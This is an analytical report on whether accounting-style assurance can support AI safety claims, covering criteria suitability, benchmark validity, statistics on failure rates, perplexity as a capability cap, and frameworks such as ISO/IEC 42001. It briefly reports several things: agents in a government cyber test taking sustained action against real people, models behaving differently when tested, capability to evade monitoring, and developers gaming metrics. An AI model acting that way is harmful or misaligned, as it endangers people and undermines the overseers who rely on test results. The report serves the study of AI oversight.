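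Laws sometimes also dictate the wording of the report. The practitioner must consider whether users might misunderstand the conclusion and whether an added explanation would prevent that. If a law prescribed the sentence "The model is safe" and no explanation could stop readers from taking it as a guarantee, the practitioner would have to decline the engagement unless the law required them to accept it. A practitioner who had to accept would again leave out any reference to the IAASB's standards.

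The main sentence of the older American rule has no such exception. As quoted in the PCAOB's *AT Section 9101*, it allows a practitioner to perform an engagement "only if he or she has reason to believe" that the subject matter can be evaluated against suitable and available criteria.

### When criteria fail after work has begun

Practitioners have only preliminary knowledge when they accept an engagement, so the IAASB requires them to determine again during planning whether the criteria are suitable. Some flaws become visible only when someone applies the criteria.

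Suppose the developer eventually proposes a narrower claim, that the model gives an unsafe reply to fewer than 1% of 2,000 patient questions when its replies are marked against a written guide, and the practitioner accepts the engagement. Some weeks later, the practitioner notices that the guide counts every reply that tells the patient to see a doctor as safe, which makes the model look safer than it is. For example, a reply that tells a patient with crushing chest pain to make an appointment for next week would pass.

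The practitioner must raise this with the developer and determine whether they can resolve it. Ideally, the developer corrects the guide and marks the replies again. If the developer refuses, the practitioner must consider withdrawing, where the law allows. A practitioner who stays must give one of three modified conclusions.

| Conclusion | When it applies to unsuitable criteria | The hospital model |
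|---|---|---|
| Qualified: the result is acceptable "except for" a stated matter | The problem is material but limited | Only the questions about skin rashes have a faulty marking guide |
| Adverse: the result is not properly stated | The criteria are likely to mislead users, and the problem is material and pervasive | The "see a doctor" rule affects replies throughout the test |
| Disclaimer: the practitioner gives no conclusion | The problem is material and pervasive, but the criteria are not likely to mislead | The guide is so unclear that trained markers cannot agree on what to count |

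Auditors have to use judgement when choosing between an adverse conclusion and a disclaimer, because vague criteria may mislead some readers and only puzzle others. The IAASB gives a clear example only for bias. It considers an adverse conclusion appropriate if the criteria produce biased information and the bias is material and pervasive.

An adverse conclusion means that the developer's figure is not a proper measurement, and the model may be better or worse than the figure suggests. A reader could easily mistake this for a finding that the model is dangerous. The public learns even less when an auditor withdraws. The auditor must consider whether to inform the developer's board or others, but hospitals may never learn that an auditor started the work and left.

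A developer that expects a bad report might ask to change the engagement to a less demanding one. The practitioner may agree only if there is a reasonable justification, such as a change in what users need or a misunderstanding about the kind of service. Failing to find enough evidence for reasonable assurance does not justify switching to limited assurance. Even when a change is justified, the practitioner may not disregard evidence already found, such as 60 dangerous replies.

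American rules on modified conclusions have been tighter for reviews, the American form of limited assurance. The Journal of Accountancy described a proposal to amend AT-C 210 to let practitioners issue a qualified conclusion or a disclaimer when they could not do all the necessary work in a review. ISAE 3000 already allows this at both levels of assurance. However, the proposal deals with missing evidence rather than unsuitable criteria.

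### What an auditor could accept instead

The practitioner cannot give the developer an opinion that its model "is safe", but could offer several other engagements. Each gives readers less than the requested opinion would have appeared to give them.

#### Narrowing the subject matter

If suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of a subject, the IAASB allows an engagement on that aspect alone. The report may need to make clear that it does not cover the whole subject. For the hospital model, the practitioner could examine whether, between January and June, the developer's staff investigated every report of patient harm within five working days. "Investigated" would need a definition, such as a signed record with a stated cause and a decision on what to change. Two practitioners who read the same records should then nearly always agree.

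Hospitals would learn whether the developer responds to reported harm, but not how often harm occurs or how much of it goes unreported. Developers may also choose aspects that are easy to measure and flattering. A report can cover several aspects, with a separate conclusion and even a different level of assurance for each. But favourable conclusions on ten aspects would not justify concluding that the model is safe unless somebody had shown that those aspects covered everything important.

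#### Developing criteria for the engagement

The developer and the hospitals could write their own criteria, such as a corrected marking guide and a maximum number of unsafe replies. Hospital doctors could decide which mistakes matter most, which would make the criteria more relevant and give the engagement a more convincing purpose. The report must warn readers that the criteria have a specific purpose and that the results may not suit other purposes.

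Readers lose the benefit of the outside scrutiny that published criteria go through. They also cannot compare the result with a rival model's if the rival's developer used a different guide. A buyer might prefer a model with 0.5% unsafe replies to one with 0.9%, even though the second rate was higher only because that developer set harder questions.

#### Restricting the report's users

When criteria make sense only to people who know their background, the practitioner can address the report to the hospitals that helped write the guide and restrict its distribution or use. This has little effect on those hospitals, but patients and other buyers cannot use the report, and the developer doesn't get the publicity it wanted.

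Restricting a report to certain readers solves problems with the availability and understanding of the criteria, but it does not make vague criteria specific enough to apply. A practitioner who cannot tell whether a model "is safe" still cannot tell when the report is meant only for hospitals.

#### Agreed-upon procedures

In a report on agreed-upon procedures, the practitioner gives findings without a conclusion. The practitioner might report putting 2,000 listed questions to version 4.1 of the model and finding that 31 replies recommended more than the maximum dose given in a named drug reference, but would not say whether 31 is too many.

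Readers do not get the practitioner's judgement on whether the checks were enough. An assurance practitioner may need to do more work if something unexpected turns up. Here, the client could leave out questions about children and the report would still be accurate, so a hospital reading it would have to notice the gap itself.

American practitioners also can't avoid the rules on criteria as easily as those elsewhere by using agreed-upon procedures, because AT-C 105 applies to these engagements too, as the Journal of Accountancy explained. They still need suitable criteria for their findings. "Above the maximum dose in the named reference" would probably qualify, but "medically inappropriate" probably wouldn't.

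Under the older American approach, the specified users of the report agreed to the practitioner's procedures and took responsibility for whether they were sufficient. The Journal of Accountancy reported in 2018 on a proposal to drop this requirement. Instead, the party hiring the practitioner would acknowledge that the procedures were appropriate for their purpose, and the practitioner could help develop them. The proposal would also allow reports for general use in many cases. This would suit a developer that wants to publish its results, but the procedures would no longer need hospitals' approval.

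Accounting firms already sell agreed-upon procedures for AI. Sensiba's *AI Accuracy* advertises them as "CPA-verified evidence of model performance". A buyer might take "verified" to mean that an accountant had concluded that the model performs well, but an agreed-upon procedures report gives no such conclusion.

#### Advisory work

The firm could also advise the developer on how to define harm, improve its tests and prepare for a later assurance engagement. This may be the most useful service for a developer that has no criteria, but it helps outsiders least because there may be no report for them to read. Advising can also prevent the firm from giving assurance later, since a practitioner who designed the tests may not be independent enough to judge the results.

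### The AICPA and CPA Canada on missing criteria

In 2025, the American and Canadian accounting bodies published a joint paper, *Closing the AI trust gap: The role of the CPA in AI assurance*. According to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*, the paper presented AI assurance as an opportunity for accountants but named the lack of suitable criteria among the more prominent obstacles. It gave explainability, interpretability and fairness as examples of qualities that auditors cannot judge consistently without such criteria. The two bodies represent people who would earn money from these engagements, so their admission that the criteria are lacking is fairly strong evidence.

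The paper's suggested response is weaker. The responsible party or the engaging party would select the criteria, and the engaging party would decide whether they were appropriate for its purposes. In the hospital case the developer is both parties, so it would choose the criteria and approve them itself. Under the proposal, the criteria should also have the usual characteristics, and ISAE 3000 would still require the practitioner to test them. The proposal therefore establishes who should look for criteria but doesn't explain where to find good ones.

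The paper raised a second difficulty: AI systems change, so evidence from one date may not apply at another. It discussed reporting on a period, such as six months or a year. This suits an engagement on the developer's controls, which a practitioner can test throughout the period. It is less helpful for a score on a fixed test, because a developer that updates its model every month could release five newer versions before the report appears.

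According to the National Law Review, Melissa Robertson of CPA Canada said many firms were "still exploring AI assurance as a service". The paper urged accountants to help shape the criteria.

### The case for going ahead anyway

*AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, published in KPMG's journal Compact, takes the opposing view that unclear standards should not keep auditors away from AI. Auditors can rely on their experience with IT systems, their professional judgement and their creativity, and they can test a model's behaviour without seeing how it works inside. Waiting carries risks because lenders, hospitals and others already use these systems on people who cannot check them.

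The article illustrates this with SmartLoan-App, a fictional system that scores loan applicants and then approves them, rejects them or refers them to staff. The auditor judges its fairness, reliability and security, each with one check of the company's controls and one test that is more technical. For fairness, the auditor reviews the company's policies and compares approval rates across groups such as men and women. For reliability, the auditor inspects monitoring logs and reruns old applications to see whether the scores and decisions stay the same. For security, the auditor tests access controls and examines about five to ten data-handling operations for proper encryption and masking.

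Part of the article's argument fits the acceptance rules. ISAE 3000 already covers AI systems, so an auditor does not have to wait for an auditing standard written for them, and the rules permit criteria tailored to one system. However, the article discusses ambiguous auditing standards and unsettled criteria together, and a practitioner can use experience and creativity to work around only the first. A private practitioner must normally decline the engagement if the criteria are unsuitable, however good the tests are.

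SmartLoan's three criteria differ in how close they are to being suitable. The reliability test is nearly suitable, because "the same application produces the same score and decision" leaves little to interpret. But this is a narrow definition of reliability, since a system that made the same bad decision every time would pass.

Fairness is much further from having suitable criteria. Suppose SmartLoan approves 62% of men and 54% of women. The article suggests measuring this gap of eight percentage points, but it sets no limit on the gap and does not say whether to compare only applicants with similar incomes. Its stated objective is to avoid "unjustified discrimination". Two auditors could both do the test correctly and still disagree about the result. One might consider the gap justified because the women in the sample earned less, while the other might consider it the discrimination the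 audit was meant to find.

Compact also recommends treating criteria as "a starting point and reference, not as a checklist", and using discretion in applying them. Practitioners need discretion when they choose criteria for a particular system. But if they keep adjusting the criteria while judging the results, different practitioners will reach different conclusions and readers will not know what standard the system met. The article acknowledges the risk of inconsistency and recommends using recognised frameworks, defining criteria for each context, explaining how the auditor chose them, and involving people from several disciplines. It also predicts that future standards will offer clearer thresholds and guidance on how much evidence is enough.

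Under ISAE 3000, the level of assurance depends on whether the practitioner has gathered enough evidence for a particular conclusion. The article's advice on reporting therefore also needs some correction, because it associates direct tests of the model with reasonable assurance and reviews of controls or documents with limited assurance. Thorough testing of controls can support reasonable assurance, but a technical test may be too thin to do so. For example, if one in ten data-handling operations were unencrypted, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 35% of the time.

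A practitioner could make the SmartLoan engagement acceptable by settling these points before signing the engagement letter. For fairness, SmartLoan and the users of the report could specify the groups, the period, the treatment of income and the largest gap allowed. Alternatively, SmartLoan could publish the gap without setting a limit, and the practitioner could report whether the figure is correct. A regulator could learn something definite about the lending decisions from either report, but the practitioner could not call the system "trustworthy" in either one.

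## Why AI safety benchmarks do not yet serve as criteria

Researchers have published hundreds of benchmarks for language models, but these fall short on most of the characteristics that make criteria suitable. Auditors also need a pass mark to judge a model by its benchmark score. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists the lack of standardised audit tools and metrics among the difficulties of auditing AI.

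### Relevance

A benchmark can help users decide about a risk only if it measures that risk, a property researchers call construct validity. A "harmlessness" test that actually rewarded good grammar would have very little construct validity, even if every laboratory that ran it got the same score.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the construct validity of 445 language model benchmarks. It started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A search of titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189 papers, and a language model cut these to 522. On a sample of 50 papers that people had also labelled, the model's F1 score, which reflects both wrong inclusions and wrong omissions, was 84%. Twenty-nine experts then removed another 77 papers and answered a fixed list of questions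 about each of the rest.

Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what their benchmark should measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about two papers in five had a widely accepted definition. Bean and colleagues single out alignment benchmarks, which often target properties with no settled meaning, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity.

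The review covers far more than safety, and only 8.1% of its benchmarks dealt with alignment. It leaves out the tests that companies and governments keep private, and everything after 2024. The experts' judgements also varied. On the 46 papers that two experts reviewed, the average kappa was 0.524, which corresponds to agreement about three times in four on a yes-or-no question. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the weaknesses are too common for a few misjudged papers to explain them.

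Another way to check relevance is to see whether tests of the same thing agree. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They grouped the benchmarks by concept, such as bias or refusal, and ranked the models on each benchmark. If two benchmarks measure bias, a model near the top of one ranking should usually be near the top of the other. Rankings from benchmarks for the same safety concept often correlated only weakly.

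An auditor therefore can't identify a criterion by naming a concept such as "refusal". A model could do well on one refusal test and badly on another, even if both scores are correct. Desai and colleagues point out that a weak correlation between two tests does not prove either invalid, because they may capture different but legitimate meanings of the same word. Readers of an assurance report would still need to know which meaning the auditor had tested.

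Some benchmarks may measure something other than what they are meant to measure. BBQ is a set of questions about social groups that researchers use to detect bias. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with their rankings on reasoning tests than with their rankings on other bias tests, perhaps because a model has to reason well to find the right answer. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. A developer could therefore appear to have reduced its model's bias when it had only improved the model's reasoning. Desai and colleagues also cite an earlier finding by Ren and others that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks closely followed their general capability.

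### Reliability

Whoever runs a benchmark must choose the wording of the instructions, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the grading method. Any of these choices can change the score, even when software scores the answers.

Suppose a model scores 100% on a reasoning test when the tester adapts the setup to the model, but 70% with the standard setup. If a rule sets a limit of 80% without specifying the setup, two auditors could reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake.

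Tests for dangerous capabilities bear more directly on safety than reasoning tests do, but their scores also depend on how the tester sets up the model. A low score is reassuring, so a tester who gives the model poor tools or too little time makes it look safer than it is. Users would want to know how the model performs in the best setup a determined attacker could build. Auditors may disagree about what that setup is, and an attacker may later find a better one.

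Benchmark scores can also depend on wording and answer format. Bean and colleagues note that language models are sensitive to small changes in wording, and recommend that benchmarks include several versions of a question. They also found that 21.1% of benchmarks require answers in a structured format, which some models have difficulty producing. On a test of dangerous knowledge, a model might produce the right answer but lose the point because of a misplaced bracket. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same score format, such as multiple choice, sometimes correlated more strongly with each other than benchmarks for the same concept did.

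Grading adds its own errors. Of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review, 17.1% used a language model as a judge for at least some answers. If the judge wrongly marked 1% of harmless answers as harmful, it would report about ten failures in 1,000 for a model that never failed. If it missed half of the harmful answers, a dangerous model's failure rate would appear to be half of what it is.

Even with perfect grading, a score from a limited number of questions is only an estimate. Suppose one model gives safe answers to 91% of 200 questions and another to 93%. The margin of error on the difference is about five percentage points, so the test can't show which model is safer. Only 16.0% of the papers in the review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

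An auditor can remove much of this variation by writing the whole procedure into the criteria, but the result would apply only to that procedure, and users might care about a different one. Models may also behave differently during testing, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*.

### Completeness

Existing benchmarks leave out many risks, partly because some tests are hard to build and others are dangerous to run. The easiest kind of test consists of one question to a model and one marked answer. Desai and colleagues limited their study to such tests to save computing power, and also left out benchmarks that need human graders. But many newer worries concern agents, which take many steps and operate other software.

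Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, belongs to a network of similar bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The network finished its first guidance on best practice in evaluation in July 2026. Its members were still raising open questions about how to evaluate agents, according to the Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

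Realistic tests can be dangerous, as the AI Security Institute found in August. It had given agents internet access during a cyber test so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker, and in a small number of runs they took sustained action against real people. The institute then paused its highest-risk cyber tests, as it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By 1 October it was able to resume most of its evaluation work, with tighter controls on internet access and real-time monitoring. An auditor who depended on the paused tests would have had no results to report in the meantime. The new controls may also make the tests less realistic, since real attackers don't work under them.

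Other risks arise before there is a finished model to test. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, the AI Security Institute warns that risks are now emerging earlier, during development. A benchmark that a developer runs just before release would come too late if the model had already caused damage inside the company.

Auditors could supplement fixed tests by inspecting random samples of a model's real conversations. This would catch some problems that no test designer had thought of, but Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist who leads the nonprofit AI lab Transluce, told Krywko that such sampling "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

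### Neutrality

A benchmark can favour some models for reasons unrelated to safety. The best-known reason is contamination, which happens when test questions end up in a model's training data. Suppose a model correctly answers 70% of questions that were not in its training data. If 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions were in that data and the model answers all 200 correctly, it will score 76%. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of benchmarks reuse material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes contamination more likely.

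Removing leaked questions may not be enough. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* that benchmark scores depend partly on how closely the word frequencies in a training corpus match those in the test, at least when testers score a model by the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. A developer whose training data happened to resemble the test's vocabulary could therefore have an advantage even if that data contained none of the test questions.

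Developers can also deliberately train for the test, which improves the score but may not change how the model handles a request phrased in a new way.

Developers can also gain an advantage by choosing which tests to report, and the weak correlations that Desai and colleagues found make this advantage larger. If all bias tests ranked models in nearly the same order, a developer would gain little from choosing among them. If the rankings were unrelated, an average model among ten would have about a 65% chance of coming first on at least one of ten tests. Real benchmarks fall between these extremes. An auditor can check that the published score is correct, but this doesn't make the choice of test neutral. It would be fairer for users or an independent body to choose the tests before anyone knew the results.

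### Understandability

Readers may also misunderstand a benchmark's score. Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of benchmarks measure something with several components, and they recommend measuring each component separately. A model that refused 99% of requests for insults and 60% of requests for weapons advice could score 95% overall if most of the test's requests were for insults. A hospital or a legislator who saw only the 95% would probably think better of the model than someone who saw both refusal rates.

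### Thresholds and confidence levels

Even a benchmark with all five characteristics would produce only a number. To reach a verdict, an auditor also needs a threshold and a rule for how confident the auditor must be that the model meets it.

Suppose users will accept a model that fails in fewer than 1% of cases, and the auditor runs *n* trials without seeing a failure. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row would be 0.99 to the power of *n*. After 100 trials this chance is still 37%, so 100 clean trials are weak evidence. For 95% confidence, the auditor must bring it down to 5%:

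0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.07

The auditor therefore needs 299 clean trials. The same calculation for other failure rates and confidence levels gives the following numbers.

| Failure rate to rule out | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% or more | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

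Showing that a failure rate is ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. At a failure rate of 0.01%, which a developer might regard as negligible, a model that received a million risky requests a day would fail 100 times a day. If a trained person needed five minutes to grade each trial, grading 29,956 trials would take about 2,500 hours.

The auditor must also decide in advance how to treat failures. A test that allows one failure needs 473 trials for 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. An auditor who planned 299 trials, saw one failure and continued until the results looked better could no longer claim 95% confidence. Strict tests can also reject good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials.

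All these numbers assume that the trials are independent and represent the situations users care about. Safety tests usually violate both assumptions.

Trials are not independent if the same weakness affects many of them. Suppose a tester writes 30 requests and uses software to produce ten variants of each. If the ten variants of a request always succeed or fail together, the tester has only 30 independent trials. If none fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 9.5%, rather than below the 1% that 300 independent trials would support. In practice the variants will agree often but not always, so the right limit will be between 1% and 9.5%, and the tester may not know where. Repeating the same request many times creates a similar problem, because it shows how consistently the model handles that request but very little about how it handles others.

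Representative trials are even harder to obtain. A pollster can draw voters from an electoral roll, but nobody has a list of all the ways people might ask a model for dangerous help. Bean and colleagues found that only 7.0% of benchmarks relied entirely on random sampling from a defined set of tasks, while 12.3% used only readily accessible material. A model's results on convenient questions may be a poor predictor of how it responds to the questions people actually ask.

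A benchmark can understate how often a model fails for attackers, because attackers search for failures. Suppose a model fails on one phrasing in 10,000. A random test would probably miss that phrasing, but an attacker who found it could use it every time and post it online for others. The model's failure rate for people using that phrasing might be close to 100%, even though its failure rate on the benchmark had not changed.

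Better statistics cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the regulation of AI. It puts the need to "define the harms and acceptable risks" first, ahead of independent verification of safety claims. This order makes sense, because a verifier needs to know what level of harm would make a claim false.

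Work on standards still has far to go. In an October statement, the AI Security Institute wrote that progress in AI had outpaced several of the practices for managing its risks. It plans to work with developers and others on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", but it does not seek to mandate requirements. Such best practice could make measurements more consistent, but it would not automatically count as established criteria, and somebody would still have to choose the pass marks.

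### The proposal to use perplexity as a yardstick

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which needs no test questions or graders, and use it to inform shared safety standards. Eight days later, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. They called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

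Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If it always gave the correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity would be 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The model's "loss" is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gives to the correct tokens, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A lower loss means better predictions.

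Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. But he saw drawbacks in using loss as the basis for a limit.

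The most serious problem with pretraining loss is its relevance. It doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code, among other things. According to Kaplan's figures, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked o3, the more capable model.

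OpenAI's own data show the same effect over a longer period. In the newsletter post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training and from models that reason before answering. But the loss fell sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, so perplexity may be a better guide to recent progress.

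Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Among downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies' models, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially because a cap would push developers to look harder for other ways to improve their models.

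Perplexity also has reliability problems because models divide text into tokens differently. Taylor and McCoy, in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, warn that this distorts comparisons. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a whole passage, and the negative logarithm of that probability is 200. The first model divides the passage into 100 tokens, which gives an average loss of 2.0 per token and a perplexity of about 7.4. The second divides it into 80 tokens, which gives an average loss of 2.5 and a perplexity of about 12.2, so it looks much worse even though both models predict the passage equally well.

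The choice of text also matters. Raschka (2026) reported in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI measured its models on code it had kept out of their training data. Mowshowitz noted that this dataset was small, as OpenAI admits. Anthropic used its own data and units, and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reported Kaplan's warning that readers can compare only the shapes of the two companies' curves, not their heights. To set one limit for both companies, they would need to measure their models in the same way.

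This problem seems solvable. Developers could agree on a passage and divide a model's total loss on it by the number of characters, which doesn't depend on how the model splits text into tokens. An independent body could keep the passage secret and replace it regularly. Two auditors with the same access to a model should then get nearly the same result.

Making the measure neutral would be harder. Developers usually want good scores, but under a limit on perplexity they would benefit from bad ones. 凤凰网 reported Kaplan's argument that a developer could change its training to worsen the loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost. An auditor could measure the loss correctly and still miss this. Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would lead companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of models departing from what people intend.

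Perplexity is incomplete for similar reasons. Pachocki proposed using it with other measurements, and Kaplan suggested three: the model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These additions would cover more of what users need to know, but auditors would need criteria for each. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, would likewise give AI's share in developing new models, and progress in monitoring them, at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

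Few readers would understand a limit such as "a perplexity of no less than 3", because the number doesn't indicate what a model can do. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Calling perplexity a model's "IQ" makes it sound more familiar but may lead readers to think it measures everything that matters.

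There is also no threshold yet. Constantin reported that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That aim is sensible, but "can still monitor" is as open to interpretation as "safe".

The proposal still has advantages. Mowshowitz considers perplexity highly useful despite its faults, particularly for tracking successive models from the same company. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called it a natural metric for setting limits. Perplexity may also be a better measure than the computing power used in training, because developers keep finding ways to achieve more with the same amount. With a shared passage and procedure, an auditor could probably confirm the perplexity a developer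 reports for its model, but could not conclude from that figure alone that the model was below a given level of danger.

### Narrow claims that benchmarks can already support

Most objections to benchmarks concern broad words such as "safe", "harmless" and "unbiased". An auditor can avoid these words and report on a narrower claim. Many researchers define what they measure in a way that others accept, and some tests, such as whether a database query returns the correct records, leave little room for dispute.

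Benchmarks are especially useful for showing that a model can do something. If a model breaks into a test computer under controlled conditions, the tester doesn't need a theory of hacking ability to conclude that it can. The tester has to rule out a leaked solution and human help, but doesn't need a representative sample, because one success is enough. A failure proves much less, since a better setup might have led to success. Auditors can therefore give firmer conclusions about the presence of a dangerous capability than about its absence.

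Comparisons can also be sound when neither score means much alone. The AI Security Institute tested the cyber skills of downloadable and closed models and found that two recent downloadable ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the test is somewhat too easy or the setup somewhat too weak, both groups may be affected similarly, so the gap may change very little. A government could use the result to estimate how soon a skill now found only in closed models will be available to everyone, but not to decide whether either group is safe.

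The same reasoning applies to two versions of one model. A developer could promise that an update will give at most five more harmful answers than the older version on a fixed set of 3,000 requests. An auditor could run both versions under the same conditions and report whether the developer kept its promise. The requests might not represent all misuse, but a sharp rise in harmful answers would still be a useful warning to customers who had already chosen the older version.

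An auditor testing an absolute claim has to define the population as well as the test. Suppose a company keeps every request its filter flagged in November, and an auditor draws 299 of them at random and gives them to the model with the filter off. Trained graders find no usable instructions for making weapons in the answers. If the graders are accurate, the auditor can be 95% confident that the model would give such instructions for fewer than 1% of that month's flagged requests. This result might help an insurer or a business customer decide how much to rely on the filter. It would not cover requests the filter missed, or new ones that attackers might invent in December.

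## What auditors of AI use as criteria instead

A practitioner who cannot give an opinion on whether a model is safe can still look for a written text that is precise enough to audit against. There are five main candidates:

- the developer's own frontier AI framework
- ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI
- the AICPA's criteria for SOC 2 reports
- the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US government's standards agency
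- AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents

Most of these concern what an organisation does. Only AIUC-1 has an outside body regularly test how a system behaves.

### The developer's own framework

A frontier AI framework typically names the dangerous abilities the developer will test for, the results that would cause concern, and the safeguards the developer would then add. The developer writes it and can amend it, although some laws now require large developers to publish one. As with any entity-developed criteria, the practitioner must check whether it is suitable, and the answer can differ from one commitment to the next. Two invented commitments show how:

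- "Before each release, we will run the 12 tests in Appendix B on the final version, and the head of safety will sign a decision on the results."
- "We will not release a model unless its safeguards are adequate to its risks."

To test the first, the practitioner needs a full list of releases. The safety team's list might omit a model that the team never tested, but billing records and server logs would show which models customers could use. For each release, the practitioner can check that the tested file is identical to the released file, that all 12 results exist, and that the signature came before the release. If the developer released eight models and tested an outdated version of one, the practitioner must judge whether that exception is material.

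The practitioner must also watch for changes to the framework. If the developer cut the list from 12 tests to seven in March, a model released in April after only seven tests would comply. The report should therefore identify which version applied when.

The second commitment fails because "adequate" has no definition. An auditor could reword it into something easy to check: "Before each release, the head of safety recorded a decision that the safeguards were adequate, with reasons." But the auditor would then be checking only that the decision and reasons were recorded, while the developer promised the public that the safeguards would be adequate. Readers could not see this difference in a report that said only that the developer "complied with its framework."

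A careful report could conclude that the developer kept certain listed commitments, in all material respects, between January and June. It would not establish whether those commitments covered the right dangers or whether the 12 tests were any good.

### From "is the system safe?" to "did the organisation do what it said?"

Auditors of AI often assess processes instead of outcomes, because processes leave records. Brown (2026) warns in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that an organisation can have excellent governance documents and still deploy a hiring model that produces biased results.

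But evidence about a process can sometimes support a conclusion about the outcome. A hospital cannot test a scalpel for bacteria without contaminating it, so it relies on records that the steriliser held a certain temperature for a certain time. These records are good evidence that the scalpel is sterile only because experiments have shown that the treatment kills even very resistant spores. Hospitals also regularly put spores in the machine to confirm that it still kills them.

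AI developers mostly lack evidence of this kind. Suppose a developer trains 100 models, 20 of them dangerous, and blocks every model that fails its tests. No harmless model fails, so the result depends on how many of the dangerous models the tests catch.

| | Good tests | Poor tests |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Models released | 82 | 98 |
| Dangerous models among those released | 2 (2.4%) | 18 (18.4%) |
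| Auditor's finding on the process | Followed every time | Followed every time |

The auditor would find a perfect record in both cases. To draw any conclusion about the released models, the auditor would also need to know what share of dangerous models the tests catch. Researchers could estimate this by planting a known dangerous behaviour in a copy of a model and checking whether the tests find it, much as hospitals use spores to check their sterilisers. The estimate might be too high, since a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arises by itself.

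The link between process and outcome is much closer for some other claims. If a company's software deletes customers' conversations after 30 days, and an auditor confirms that it ran properly and covered every copy, then older conversations are gone. Nobody yet knows of a training process that is as dependable at making a model respond safely to every new request.

Auditors also learn something when a developer has not followed its process. If the developer skipped its tests, its claim that the model is safe is unsupported, although the model may still be harmless.

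### ISO/IEC 42001 and the rules for its certifiers

The international standards organisations ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. National standards bodies comment and vote on drafts of such standards, so ISO/IEC 42001 is easier to justify as established criteria than most texts on AI.

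An organisation that wants a certificate hires a certification body, whose auditors read the organisation's policies, interview its staff and sample its records. They might check whether the organisation carried out the risk assessments that its own procedures require. Accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States and UKAS in Britain, check the certification bodies.

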